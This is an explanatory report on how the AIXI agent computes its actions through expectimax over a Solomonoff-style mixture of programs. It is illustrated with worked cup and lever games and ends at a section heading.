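# How AIXI Chooses Its Actions, and Why Its Definition Contains No Model of Itself

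## The agent, the environment and the terms of the definition

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent, which tries to collect as much numerical reward as it can from an environment it does not know in advance. To choose an action, AIXI works through a tree of possible futures up to some final time step. It picks the best action at each of its own moves and averages over the environment's possible responses. The probabilities come from all computer programs that fit its experience so far, with shorter programs given more weight. Marcus Hutter introduced the definition in April 2000 in the paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He developed it further in the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), and Hutter, Quarel and Catt later wrote a textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*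 (2024). This report explains how AIXI computes an action and where the agent itself appears in that computation.

The idea has stayed the same since the paper of 2000, but some terms have changed. That paper uses "AIξ" for the agent and "credit" for reward. Most of the definitions below follow a gentler introduction, Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can run it as defined. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) built a working approximation and treated the original as a standard of optimal behaviour, much as minimax is a standard for game playing. AIXI is still a reference point. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report which Hutter co-wrote, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place "Universal AI" at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence.

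### One cycle of interaction

The agent and the environment take turns. In cycle t the agent writes an action a_t. The environment reads the action and writes a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t. The agent reads the percept, and cycle t+1 begins.

Hutter pictures this as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes according to fixed rules. One machine, p, is the agent and the other, q, is the environment. They share two tapes. p writes actions on the first for q to read, and q writes percepts on the second for p to read. On both tapes the reading head has to stay behind the writing head, so neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it. Each machine also has its own work tape for intermediate calculations, which the other machine cannot access. The work tapes are empty at the start.

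So q can respond to the agent's actions, but it has no access to the computation that produces them, and nothing q writes can alter p's work tape. The environment can affect the agent only by sending it a percept.

Without rewards, the agent and the environment are symmetrical, so swapping their labels would change nothing. Hutter deliberately breaks the symmetry with rewards because humans will eventually be the agent's environment, and they want to dictate what counts as good. The environment may also learn from the agent, but the definition doesn't require it to.

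*Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes AIXI as an agent "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment", meaning only that two tapes connect the agent to q. The word "embedded" can mislead a newcomer because later writers use it for an agent whose own computation is part of the world it acts on.

### The terms in one game

A small game illustrates the vocabulary. In each of three cycles, a host hides a ball under one of two cups, and the agent lifts the left cup (L) or the right cup (R). The host then shows where the ball was, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it lifted the cup with the ball and 0 otherwise. In the first cycle, the host picks a cup at random. After that, with probability 3/4, he puts the ball under the cup that the agent did not lift in the previous cycle.

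| Term | Meaning | In the cup game |
|---|---|---|
| Percept, e_t | What the agent receives in one cycle: an observation and a reward | (right, 0): the ball was under the right cup, and the agent had lifted the left one |
| Reward, r_t | The number in the percept | 1 for finding the ball, 0 for missing it |
| History, h | The alternating record of actions and percepts so far | L (right, 0) R (right, 1) |
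| Policy, π | A rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history | Start with L, then lift whichever cup you did not lift last |
| Environment, ν | A rule that gives the probability of the next percept for every history and action | The host's habits: after L, the ball goes under the right cup with probability 3/4 |
| Horizon | How far ahead rewards count | The last cycle, m = 3 |
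| Value | The expected sum of rewards from a given history up to the horizon | From the start, the switching policy is worth 1/2 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 2 |

An agent that lifts the left cup every time does half as well, with a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.

A policy must give an action for every history, including off-policy histories, which its own choices would never produce. The switching rule, for example, never lifts L twice in a row, but it still gives an action for a history in which that happened.

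The next percept may depend on the entire history. Much of reinforcement learning assumes instead that the environment has a current state, which is enough to predict what comes next. Hutter uses the complete history as the state, so no state ever recurs. This is hardly a restriction at the sizes he has in mind, because the agent lives for about 2^32 cycles and a single cycle has about 2^65536 possible combinations of action and percept. Such an agent can't learn by waiting for the same situation to recur.

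The agent's horizon can be fixed or moving. In Hutter's basic case, the last cycle m is fixed, so the agent in cycle t adds up the rewards r_t + … + r_m and looks fewer cycles ahead as the end approaches. A moving horizon always covers the same number of cycles ahead. Veness and colleagues use a moving horizon and call its length m, but here m always means the last cycle. In either case, the agent needs to look beyond the next reward. In Hutter's example, the agent plays a series of chess games and receives a reward only at the end of a game it wins, so it would play terribly if it maximised only its next reward.

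### Probabilities of percepts, given actions

The expression ν(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t) is the probability that the environment ν produces the percepts e_1 to e_t if the agent takes the actions a_1 to a_t. The double bar separates the percepts, to which ν assigns probabilities, from the actions, which are inputs and have no probability under ν.

Take the actions L, R and the percepts (left, 1), (right, 1). The ball is under the left cup in the first cycle with probability 1/2, and then under the right cup with probability 3/4, so

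ν((left, 1), (right, 1) ‖ L, R) = 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.

Four pairs of percepts are possible after L, R, and their probabilities are 3/8, 1/8, 3/8 and 1/8, which sum to one. The probabilities also sum to one for each of the other three pairs of actions. Summing ν over all percepts and all actions therefore gives four, so ν is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. Hutter noted in 2000 that the mixture ξ, the weighted average of environments that AIXI uses for prediction, is a probability distribution in the agent's inputs but not in its outputs. He counted this among the reasons why performance guarantees for the agent are hard to prove.

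The number 3/4 can describe a host who really behaves at random, or an observer's uncertainty about a host who follows some fixed scheme the observer doesn't know. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and ν can stand for the true environment or for an agent's model of it.

Environments also have to be *chronological*: a percept may depend on the actions up to and including the current one, but not on later actions. As a formula,

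Σ ν(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t) = ν(e_1 … e_(t−1) ‖ a_1 … a_(t−1)),

where the sum runs over all possible values of the last percept e_t. The last action a_t appears on the left of the equation and drops out on the right. In the cup game, after a first action L, the first percept is (left, 1) with probability 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2 whether the second action is L or R.

No ν that satisfies the condition can describe a host who announces in the first cycle which cup the agent will lift in the second, and is right whatever the agent goes on to do, because the first percept would then depend on the second action. The condition does allow a host who guesses the agent's next lift from its past lifts, however good he gets at it. It also allows a host whose ball always turns up under the other cup, because the percept comes after the action.

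### Prior, posterior and the weight of a program

An agent that doesn't know its environment can spread its belief over several candidate environments. The *prior* is a candidate's weight before any evidence, and the *posterior* is its weight afterwards. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability that the candidate gave to the percepts the agent received, then divides the results by their total so that the posteriors sum to one.

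Suppose the agent considers two hosts, the dodging one and a fair one who always picks a cup at random, and gives each a prior of 1/2. It lifts L and finds the ball, then lifts R and finds the ball again. The probability of this is 3/8 with the dodging host and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 with the fair host. Multiplying by the priors gives 3/16 and 2/16. Dividing each by their sum gives a posterior of 3/5 for the dodging host and 2/5 for the fair host.

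The calculation uses the probability of finding the ball under the right cup given that the agent lifted R, but no probability that the agent would lift R. The agent's choices only determine which conditional probabilities enter the calculation.

AIXI's candidates are deterministic programs, each of which outputs one definite series of percepts for a given series of actions. Each program therefore gives the actual percepts a probability of either one or zero, so applying Bayes' rule amounts to discarding the programs that got a percept wrong. Hutter (2012) describes AIXI's learning this way in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, as the elimination of programs once they contradict the history. The remaining programs keep their weights relative to one another. Deterministic programs can still represent chance, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a weighted collection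 of deterministic ones.

The remaining term is the prior. In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) calls the choice of prior a topic of debate in its own right. Hutter's choice, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s, gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). A 10-bit program gets 1/1024, and every further bit halves the weight.

The formula comes from a thought experiment in which a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program) is fed random bits, each chosen by tossing a fair coin. The chance that the first ℓ tosses produce one particular program of length ℓ is 1/2 multiplied by itself ℓ times, or 2^(−ℓ). For these chances to work as weights, their sum mustn't exceed one, but with infinitely many programs it could. The standard solution is to use a machine on which no program is the beginning of another. If the only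 programs were 0, 10 and 110, the weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the missing 1/8 would belong to inputs that start with 111 and never become a program. AIXI can still use weights that sum to less than one, since it only has to compare actions with one another.

Random tosses therefore favour short programs without a separate rule for simplicity. One can read this as a numerical form of Occam's razor, combined with an older principle, attributed to Epicurus, of keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence. It is hard to call this weighting neutral, though, because a program's length depends on the language of the machine that runs it. Hutter regards this dependence as slight, since switching machines changes lengths by at most a constant. But a 20-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a million, which can take a lot of evidence to overcome.

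### What has to be finite

To keep the mathematics simple, Hutter assumes that there are finitely many possible actions and percepts, that rewards lie between zero and some maximum, and that the horizon is finite.

Finitely many actions guarantee that a best one exists. If the actions were numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and action n yielded a reward of 1 − 1/n, every action would have a better one after it. Finitely many percepts and bounded rewards ensure that expected rewards are finite. Without these limits, the reward could be 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, which would make the expected reward infinite. The finite horizon keeps the sum of rewards over time finite. Over an endless future, a policy that yields 1 in every cycle and a policy that yields 1 in every second cycle would both have an infinite total, so they couldn't be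 ranked by their totals.

The ban on negative rewards matters less. Hutter needs it only for AIXItl, a time-limited version of the agent, and his 2012 chess example gives a reward of −1 for a loss. Adding 1 to every reward would remove the negative reward. Over a fixed number of cycles, it would also raise the value of every policy by the same amount, provided that the percept probabilities sum to one.

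Many of the theorems still hold without some of these assumptions. Catt, for instance, keeps the set of actions finite and the rewards between 0 and 1, but allows a countably infinite set of observations and uses discount weights on future rewards instead of a last cycle.

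## Computing one action when the environment is known

Suppose the agent already knows ν, so it has the correct probability of every percept after every history and action. It knows the habits of the dodging host, for example, though not where he will hide the ball next. Such an agent has no rules left to discover and only needs to plan. Hutter calls the agent that plans perfectly AIμ, where μ is the true environment, and obtains AIXI from it by replacing μ with the mixture ξ. He acknowledges that this half of the theory is the standard theory of sequential decisions, and in 2000 he pointed out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory already contains the method as a special case.

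The calculation uses ν(e | h, a), the probability that the next percept is e, given the history h and the action a. This equals the double-bar probability of all the percepts up to and including e, divided by the double-bar probability of the percepts before e. If the agent has lifted L and found the ball, and now lifts R, it finds the ball again with probability 3/8 ÷ 1/2 = 3/4.

### The recursion

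The agent works backwards from the last cycle. Let V(h) be the highest expected sum of rewards that any policy can achieve from the history h up to cycle m, and let V(h, a) be the same quantity when the next action is a. Three rules define both.

V(h) = 0, if h already contains m cycles.

Rewards after cycle m don't count, so there is nothing left to collect. This gives the calculation its starting point.

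V(h, a) = Σ ν(e | h, a) · [r + V(hae)], summed over all percepts e.

Here r is the reward in the percept e, and hae is the history h followed by a and e. For each possible next percept, the agent adds the immediate reward r to the value of hae and multiplies the result by the percept's probability. The sum of these products is an expected value.

V(h) = max V(h, a) over all actions a, if h contains fewer than m cycles.

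The agent can choose its action, so a history is worth as much as the best action available there.

V(h) depends on V(h, a), which depends on V for a history one cycle longer. This recursion ends because the value is 0 after m cycles.

The agent then takes the action with the highest value V(h, a). This action is written argmax V(h, a), and its value is max V(h, a). If several actions tie, *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) allows any way of choosing between them. Hutter suggests taking the first in alphabetical order, just to have a definite answer. The whole procedure is usually called *expectimax* because it alternates between expected values and maxima.

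### A game with two levers

The cup game is a poor test of planning because the host's next move depends only on which cup the agent lifted last, and the agent knows which cup it lifted without looking at the percept. The agent could choose its three lifts in advance (L, R, L) and do as well as any policy can.

In a more interesting example, a machine has two levers. Lever L always gives a reward of 0.6. The first pull of lever R gives a reward of either 1 or 0, each with probability ½, and every later pull of R gives the same reward as the first. The agent knows these rules, but until it pulls R, it doesn't know which reward R gives. It observes nothing except its rewards.

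Let m = 2. The agent starts with the three histories that can precede the last cycle. Rewards after that cycle don't count, so the value of each action in it is its expected reward.

| History before the last cycle | Value of L | Value of R | Value of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, which paid 0.6 | 0.6 | ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5 | 0.6 |
| R, which paid 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| R, which paid 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

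Now the agent can evaluate its first action. If it pulls L, it gets 0.6 and reaches a history worth 0.6. If it pulls R, it either gets 1 and reaches a history worth 1, or gets 0 and reaches a history worth 0.6:

V(L) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

V(R) = ½(1 + 1) + ½(0 + 0.6) = 1.3

So the agent pulls R. With m = 1 it would pull L, because a single pull of R is worth only 0.5, while a pull of L is worth 0.6. R has the lower expected payment on the first pull in both games, so it is the better choice when m = 2 only because the agent can use the first payment to choose its second action.

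Choosing R is risky, because half the time the agent ends up with a total of 0.6, when two pulls of L would have given it 1.2 for certain. Expectimax chooses R anyway because it compares expected sums of rewards and gives no extra weight to safety. R's advantage is also fairly small. If L gave a reward of 2/3 instead of 0.6, both actions would be worth 4/3 and the agent could choose either.

In longer games it becomes more worthwhile to try R. With n cycles left, an agent that pulls R at once and then stays with the better lever expects

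½ · n + ½ · 0.6 · (n − 1) = 0.8n − 0.3,

while an agent that always pulls L gets 0.6n. Over ten cycles that is 7.7 against 6. Each cycle of delay before trying R costs 0.2, so whenever at least two cycles remain, the agent should try R immediately. Nobody has to program this curiosity into the agent as a separate drive. Veness and colleagues make the same point about planning with an uncertain model of the environment: the agent will choose an action for the sake of information if it expects the information to lead to more reward later.

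But a longer horizon doesn't always change the decision. Suppose a mechanic resets the machine after every second cycle, so that R's payment is again uncertain. With m = 4, the best expected total is 1.3 + 1.3 = 2.6, and the agent plays each pair of cycles as it would with m = 2. Nothing it does in the first pair affects the second, so the second pair adds 1.3 to the value of every action in the first. Hutter proves that in any environment made up of independent episodes, such as a series of unrelated chess games, extending the horizon past the end of the current episode doesn't change the next action.

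### The recursion in one line

Substituting the rules into one another gives a single formula for the action in cycle t:

a_t = argmax_(a_t) Σ_(e_t) max_(a_(t+1)) Σ_(e_(t+1)) … max_(a_m) Σ_(e_m) (r_t + … + r_m) · ν(e_t … e_m | h, a_t … a_m)

The last factor is the probability of the series of percepts from e_t to e_m, given the history and the actions from a_t to a_m. The bracket before it contains the total reward for that series. The operators in front alternate between the agent's moves and the environment's, in chronological order. The outermost operator is an argmax because the agent needs an action there, while at later moves it only needs a value.

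With m = 2, the substitution is short enough to write out. The recursion gives

max_(a_1) Σ_(e_1) ν(e_1 | a_1) · [r_1 + max_(a_2) Σ_(e_2) ν(e_2 | a_1 e_1 a_2) · r_2].

By the time the agent picks a_2, it has already received r_1. Adding r_1 to the value of every possible second action doesn't change which of them is best, so r_1 can move inside the second maximum. It can also move inside the sum over e_2, because the probabilities there add up to one. The factor ν(e_1 | a_1) can move inwards too, since it is never negative and multiplies all the options equally. Multiplied by the probability of e_2, it becomes the probability of both percepts, which leaves

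max_(a_1) Σ_(e_1) max_(a_2) Σ_(e_2) (r_1 + r_2) · ν(e_1 e_2 ‖ a_1 a_2).

For a first pull of R, this is (1 + 1) · ½ + (0 + 0.6) · ½ = 1.3, as before.

Moving r_1 inside the sum over e_2 is valid only if the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the first reward is certain to be 1, and what follows is equally likely to be a second percept with reward 0 or nothing. The recursion gives a value of 1, but the one-line formula gives ½ because it counts the first reward only when a second percept arrives. Leike and Hutter therefore treat the two forms as separate definitions in the general case. They recommend the recursive one for an agent with an endless future, because ordinary computation can then approximate a nearly optimal agent. The two forms agree in a known environment whose probabilities add up to one.

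### Plans that respond to percepts

Each max in the formula comes after the percepts the agent will have seen by then and before those it won't have seen. Hutter insists on this chronological order because it lets each action depend on the percepts before it.

Suppose that someone moves both maxima to the front and writes max max Σ Σ. The agent would now have to choose both actions before seeing any percept. In the lever game, it has four sequences to choose from:

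- LL is worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.
- LR is worth 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.
- RL is worth 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.
- RR is worth ½ · 2 + ½ · 0 = 1.

The best sequence is LL, so this agent would pull L first. The correct calculation chooses R.

AIXI is often summarized as finding the best sequence of actions and carrying out the first one. For example, Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, writes that AIXI selects "the first action of an action sequence maximizing" predicted reward up to the horizon. He was condensing Hutter's work into a few lines of a historical overview, not proposing a different agent. But an agent built literally from that sentence would differ from AIXI and would pull the wrong lever in the lever game.

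Planning again after every percept does not correct such an agent in the lever game. After each pull of L, the best sequence for the remaining cycles still consists entirely of L, so the agent pulls L until the end. Over ten cycles it collects 6, when it could have expected 7.7. It would change levers if it ever saw R yield 1, but it has no reason to pull R. Planning again lets an agent react to what has happened, but the agent also has to take its later reactions into account when it compares its options now.

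The summary is correct if the environment is deterministic and the agent knows it. The agent can predict every percept, so it loses nothing by fixing its actions in advance. Hutter starts with this case. The agent can find the best policy by going through all possible behaviours, and Hutter remarks that the unrealistic assumption makes the problem trivial.

The word "policy" can add to the confusion, because some authors use it for a fixed sequence of actions. *AXIOM* (2025), a paper about an agent that learns to play simple games, uses it this way. The agent scores each sequence by its expected utility plus the information it should yield about the game. Expectimax doesn't need a separate term for information to choose R in the lever game, because its tree contains the later actions that use the information, so the expected reward already includes the information's value.

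Putting every average before every maximum is also wrong. This is the opposite mistake, because the agent would then know which machine it had before it pulled anything. It would pull R twice if R pays 1 and L twice if R pays 0, so it could expect ½ · 2 + ½ · 1.2 = 1.6. No real policy achieves this, because the agent has to pull R to find out what R pays. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves in general that the best value in a weighted combination of environments is at most the weighted average of the best values in each. In the lever game, an agent that must commit in advance can expect 1.2, an agent that responds to percepts 1.3 and a clairvoyant agent 1.6.

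### Searching over whole policies

Another way to get the right answer is to keep the maximisation at the front but choose between policies instead of action sequences. A policy can give different actions after different percepts, so the agent can choose one in advance and still respond to what it perceives.

In the lever game with m = 2, policies can behave in six different ways:

| First action | Second action | Value |
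|---|---|---|
| L | L | 1.2 |
| L | R | 1.1 |
| R | R in either case | 1.0 |
| R | R after a 1, L after a 0 | 1.3 |
| R | L after a 1, R after a 0 | 0.8 |
| R | L in either case | 1.1 |

The best policy is "R, then R after a 1, otherwise L", with a value of 1.3. Its first action is R, so the agent pulls R, the same action the recursion gives.

The policy method and the recursion always give the same action if both describe the same environment (Hutter 2003, Theorem 5). With the policy method, the agent considers every policy consistent with its history, calculates each one's expected reward up to the horizon, and takes the next action of the best one. In this version, Hutter describes the environment as a weighted collection of deterministic environments. For the two descriptions to match, the total weight of the deterministic environments that respond to a_1 … a_t with the percepts e_1 …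 e_t must equal ν(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t).

For the lever game, the collection contains two machines, each with a weight of ½. R always pays 1 on the first machine and always pays 0 on the second. The best policy collects 2 from the first and 0.6 from the second, so the average is again 1.3. As with the host in the cup game, the calculation is the same whether R's payment is random or fixed but unknown.

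In his paper of 2000, Hutter proves the result for an agent with two cycles left and states that the general proof is the same with messier notation. The argument has three steps, which are easy to follow in the lever game:

1. With two cycles left, all that matters about a policy is its first action a_1 and a function a_2(·), which gives the second action for each possible first percept.
2. The agent can group the deterministic environments by the percepts they would produce. Within each group the rewards are the same, so only the group's total weight matters, and this is the probability that ν gives to those percepts.
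3. Choosing the best function a_2(·) comes to the same thing as choosing the best second action separately for each percept.

The third step is the important one. As a formula, it is

max_(a_2(·)) Σ_(e_1) F(e_1, a_2(e_1)) = Σ_(e_1) max_(a_2) F(e_1, a_2),

where F is the contribution of one first percept to the expected total. Suppose that the agent has pulled R. If R paid 1, the contribution is ½ · 2 = 1 when the agent pulls R again and ½ · 1.6 = 0.8 when it switches to L. If R paid 0, the contribution is 0 with R and ½ · 0.6 = 0.3 with L. The function can combine either number from the first case with either number from the second. The best combination therefore takes the larger number in each case, and 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. A fixed sequence can't do this, because its second action has to be the same in both cases. It gets either 1 + 0 or 0.8 + 0.3.

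This step relies on the assumption that what happens after a payment of 1 doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after a payment of 0. This is always true in Hutter's setup, because ν's only inputs are the actions the agent has carried out. If a machine had access to the agent's whole policy, it could pay 1 for R only to agents that would have kept pulling R after a 0. The agent could then no longer optimise the two cases separately, and the proof would fail. The agent and the environment have separate work tapes, which rules out such a machine.

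The recursion takes less computation than the search through policies. Leike and Hutter note that only finitely many policies differ within the first m cycles, so the search ends, but their number grows extremely fast with m. With two actions and two possible percepts in every cycle, a policy for five cycles has to specify 31 actions, one for each series of percepts the agent might have received before acting. That makes 2^31 policies, or about two billion, while the tree for the same problem has 4^5 = 1,024 leaves.

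The recursion also finds the best action at histories that the best policy never reaches. Take a policy that starts with R and responds correctly to R's reward, but would pull R in the second cycle if it had pulled L in the first. Its value from the start is still 1.3, because the error never affects its rewards. A search for the policy with the highest value at the start can't detect this error, but the recursion can, because it compares 0.6 with 0.5 at that history just as it compares the actions at every other history.

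For the histories that a policy can reach, there is no such gap. Leike shows in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that a policy with the best possible value at the start takes an optimal action at every history it can reach. He also warns that this isn't true of policies that are only nearly optimal. An agent that pulls R in both cycles, whatever happens, has a value of 1.0 at the start, 0.3 less than the best policy. But if R gives 0 the first time, pulling R again gives 0, while L would give 0.6. This loss of 0.6 lowers the value at the start by only 0.3 because it happens half the time.

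### Complete histories as states

The recursion is a form of the Bellman equation, the central equation of reinforcement learning. That equation sets the value of a state equal to the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. In Hutter's correspondence, the complete history is the state, ν(e | h, a) is the probability of moving from one state to the next, and V is the value function.

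There is a Bellman equation for any policy, good or bad, as well as for the best one. If π(a | h) is the probability that a policy chooses the action a after the history h, the value of that policy satisfies

V_π(h) = Σ π(a | h) · V_π(h, a), summed over all actions a,

and the rule for V_π(h, a) is the same as the rule for V(h, a), with V_π in place of V. An agent that tosses a fair coin in each cycle to choose between the levers has a value of 1.1 in the two-cycle game. Expectimax replaces this average over actions with a maximum. The probabilities π(a | h) then drop out, so the agent can calculate V(h) without them.

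In most applications of the Bellman equation, states recur. A robot in a maze may return to the same junction many times, so the junction's value can depend on the values of places from which the robot may come back to it. Programmers often solve such equations by starting with rough values and correcting them repeatedly until they settle. A complete history never recurs, so the agent can calculate all the values in a single pass through the tree, starting from the leaves.

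The disadvantage is that the agent can't reuse any of its work. The lever game has only three situations, in which R is untried, is known to give a reward of 1, or is known to give a reward of 0. The situation and the number of cycles left determine the best action. A short table would therefore be enough to evaluate a game of a thousand cycles, whereas the tree of complete histories would be enormous. The agent uses complete histories because they work even if the environment changes its behaviour over time or hides part of its state. Hutter sees no universal measure of similarity that would let the agent merge histories in every environment. He also finds the one-line formula more natural for his purposes than a Bellman equation, since complete histories never repeat.

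Minimax, the classic method for games such as chess, takes the minimum at the opponent's moves, where expectimax takes an average. Hutter notes that his agent reduces to a minimax player if its environment is a minimax player. Expectiminimax, for games such as backgammon, takes the maximum at the player's own moves, the minimum at the opponent's and an average at each roll of the dice.

### One action at a time

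The calculation covers every cycle up to m, but the agent carries out only one action. It then receives a percept, adds the action and the percept to its history, and repeats the calculation from there.

Suppose the agent in the lever game has pulled R and received 1. In the new calculation, with one cycle left, the agent compares 1 for R with 0.6 for L, so it pulls R again. If it had received 0, it would have compared 0 for R with 0.6 for L and switched to L. The first calculation already included both comparisons, in the second and third rows of the table of histories.

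This agreement holds whenever the last cycle is fixed, because the tree that the agent evaluates after the percept is then a branch of the tree it evaluated before. The percepts, their conditional probabilities and the remaining rewards are the same in both. Leaving out the reward that the agent already has makes no difference, since it would add the same amount to every option. Hutter states that, for any constant m, an agent that plans again in every cycle behaves like an agent that chose the best policy at the start and kept to it. If several actions tie, the new calculation might select a different one of equal value.

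This works only if the horizon is fixed. If it moves, the agent may abandon its earlier plan. More generally, the agent must give the reward in a particular cycle the same weight in every calculation, even as that cycle approaches. Then reaching a history doesn't change what the agent had planned to do there. Leike makes this condition explicit in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* for agents that give less weight to later rewards.

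The calculation should also use the correct environment. If lever L paid 0.3, the resulting history would have probability zero under ν, so the conditional probability of the next percept would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An agent that knows its environment never encounters such a history. If the agent's ν had a milder error, such as giving R a 0.5 probability of paying 1 when the true probability is 0.1, the agent could still follow its plan of pulling R and responding to the payment. But it would collect only 0.1 · 2 + 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.74 on average, instead of the 1.3 it expected.

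Since the new calculation gives the same result as the old plan, the agent doesn't need to remember the plan. It could work out a complete policy before the first cycle and look up its actions from then on, or it could keep only the history and calculate each action afresh. Hutter's formula calculates a_t afresh, using only the history h, the environment ν and the last cycle m.

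## Replacing the known environment with a mixture over all programs

AIXI doesn't know the true environment μ. It runs the same expectimax calculation as the informed agent AIμ, but takes its probabilities from the mixture ξ, which averages over every environment in a very large class.

### The mixture

For a given series of actions, ξ assigns each series of percepts the weighted average of the probabilities that the environments in the hypothesis class assign to it:

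ξ(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t).

Every prior weight w_ν is positive, and the weights sum to at most one.

The class contains all chronological environments that are *lower semicomputable*, which means that some program can approximate their probabilities from below. The program prints a rising series of numbers, perhaps 0.2, then 0.31, then 0.33, that converges to the probability, but its output doesn't show how far the latest number is from the limit. The class includes every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy, and some whose probabilities it can only approximate from below. Bayesian agents usually work well only if the true environment is in their class. Leike and Hutter consider this a weak assumption for AIXI because its class is so large.

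The mixture ξ averages over the lower semicomputable environments because a program can list them, whereas no program can list exactly the computable ones. A program can also approximate ξ, the weighted sum of the listed environments, from below. This makes ξ itself lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class it averages over.

Hutter usually writes ξ in terms of programs:

ξ(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q that respond to a_1 … a_t with e_1 … e_t.

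In this version, the rising series of numbers comes from running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ(q)) each time another program q finishes printing the percepts e_1 … e_t. The total never falls, and it approaches ξ. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that the two formulas are equivalent for the theory, though they needn't give exactly the same numbers.

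### The equation in one line

With the program form of ξ, the action in cycle t is

a_t = argmax_(a_t) Σ_(e_t) max_(a_(t+1)) Σ_(e_(t+1)) … max_(a_m) Σ_(e_m) (r_t + … + r_m) · Σ_(q: q(a_1 … a_m) = e_1 … e_m) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The alternating maxima and sums and the bracketed total reward are the same as for a known environment. Only the final sum, which gives the weight of one path through the tree, is new. It adds up the weights of all programs that would produce exactly the percepts on that path in response to the actions on it.

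The history enters only through that final sum. A program q counts only if it reproduces the percepts e_1 … e_(t−1) that the agent has already received and then continues with the hypothetical percepts e_t … e_m. Besides the equation, a user has to specify the last cycle (the horizon), the possible actions and percepts, and the universal machine that runs the programs. Hutter thinks only the choice of horizon has a nontrivial effect.

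The formula for a known environment contained a conditional probability, the probability of the future given the history. The equation above has the weight of the whole series instead, past included. To get the conditional probability, one would divide by

ξ(e_1 … e_(t−1) ‖ a_1 … a_(t−1)),

which is the total weight of the programs that fit the past. This number is positive and doesn't depend on any action the agent is still considering, so it is the same at every leaf of the tree. Suppose it is 0.001. The equation might then give 0.0012 for lever L and 0.0013 for lever R, while division would give 1.2 and 1.3. R has the higher value in both cases. The division is necessary only if someone wants to read the values as expected rewards, so Hutter leaves it out.

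### Learning inside the tree

The equation has no separate step in which the agent updates its beliefs, because the condition under the last sum already excludes every program that got a percept wrong. If one does carry out the division, the prediction for a single percept becomes

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w_ν(h) · ν(e | h, a),

where w_ν(h) is the posterior weight of ν after the history h. The same formula applies to hypothetical histories. At a node five cycles ahead, AIXI predicts with the beliefs it would hold if it had received the five percepts on the way there. The tree therefore contains everything the agent might learn before the horizon, and the actions it would take as a result.

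In the lever game, suppose the hypothesis class contains only the machine on which R always pays 1, with weight w, and the machine on which R always pays 0, with weight 1 − w. The mixture then gives

- ξ(1 ‖ R) = w · 1 + (1 − w) · 0 = w for a first pull of R that pays 1,
- ξ(1, 1 ‖ R, R) = w · 1 + (1 − w) · 0 = w for two pulls that both pay 1.

The probability that R gives 1 is therefore w/w = 1 after it has given 1, and 0/(1 − w) = 0 after it has given 0. Pulling L leaves w unchanged, because the 0.6 for L is the same in both environments. With w = ½, these are the probabilities of the original game.

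### When the unknown lever is worth trying

With m cycles left, an agent that pulls R at once collects m if R pays 1. If R pays 0, it gets nothing in the first cycle and then 0.6 in each of the remaining m − 1. An agent that always pulls L collects 0.6m. Trying R is at least as good if

w · m + (1 − w) · 0.6 · (m − 1) ≥ 0.6m,

which simplifies to

w ≥ 0.6 / (0.4m + 0.6).

| Cycles left, m | Smallest w at which trying R is best |
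|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.015 |

With one cycle left, the agent needs 60 per cent confidence that R is the good lever to try it, because it can't use what it learns. With a hundred cycles left, 1.5 per cent is enough. As in the original game, if R is worth trying, the agent tries it at once, without an exploration bonus or occasional random actions.

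The same inequality shows how an agent can stay ignorant. If w = 0.1 and m = 10, the agent pulls L and learns nothing about R. In the next cycle w is still 0.1, but only nine cycles remain and the threshold is higher, so the agent pulls L again and never tries R. If R in fact always gives a reward of 1, the agent collects 6 instead of 10, and none of its percepts contradicts its beliefs.

This is compatible with Hutter's result that, if μ is computable, ξ's predictions converge rapidly to μ's along the history that the agent actually produces. The result holds for any series of actions. The agent in the example correctly predicts 0.6 for each pull of L, but this doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about the actions it avoids. Leike and Hutter point out in their paper on bad priors that AIXI learns the value of its own behaviour, but in general not the value of the alternatives.

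Some failures are unavoidable for any agent. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action determines all the rewards. In one, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle and action 1 leads to a reward of 0 in every cycle, and in the other it is the reverse. Whichever action an agent takes first, it will get a reward of 0 in every cycle in one of the two environments, and it doesn't know which one it is in.

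### Priors that prevent exploration

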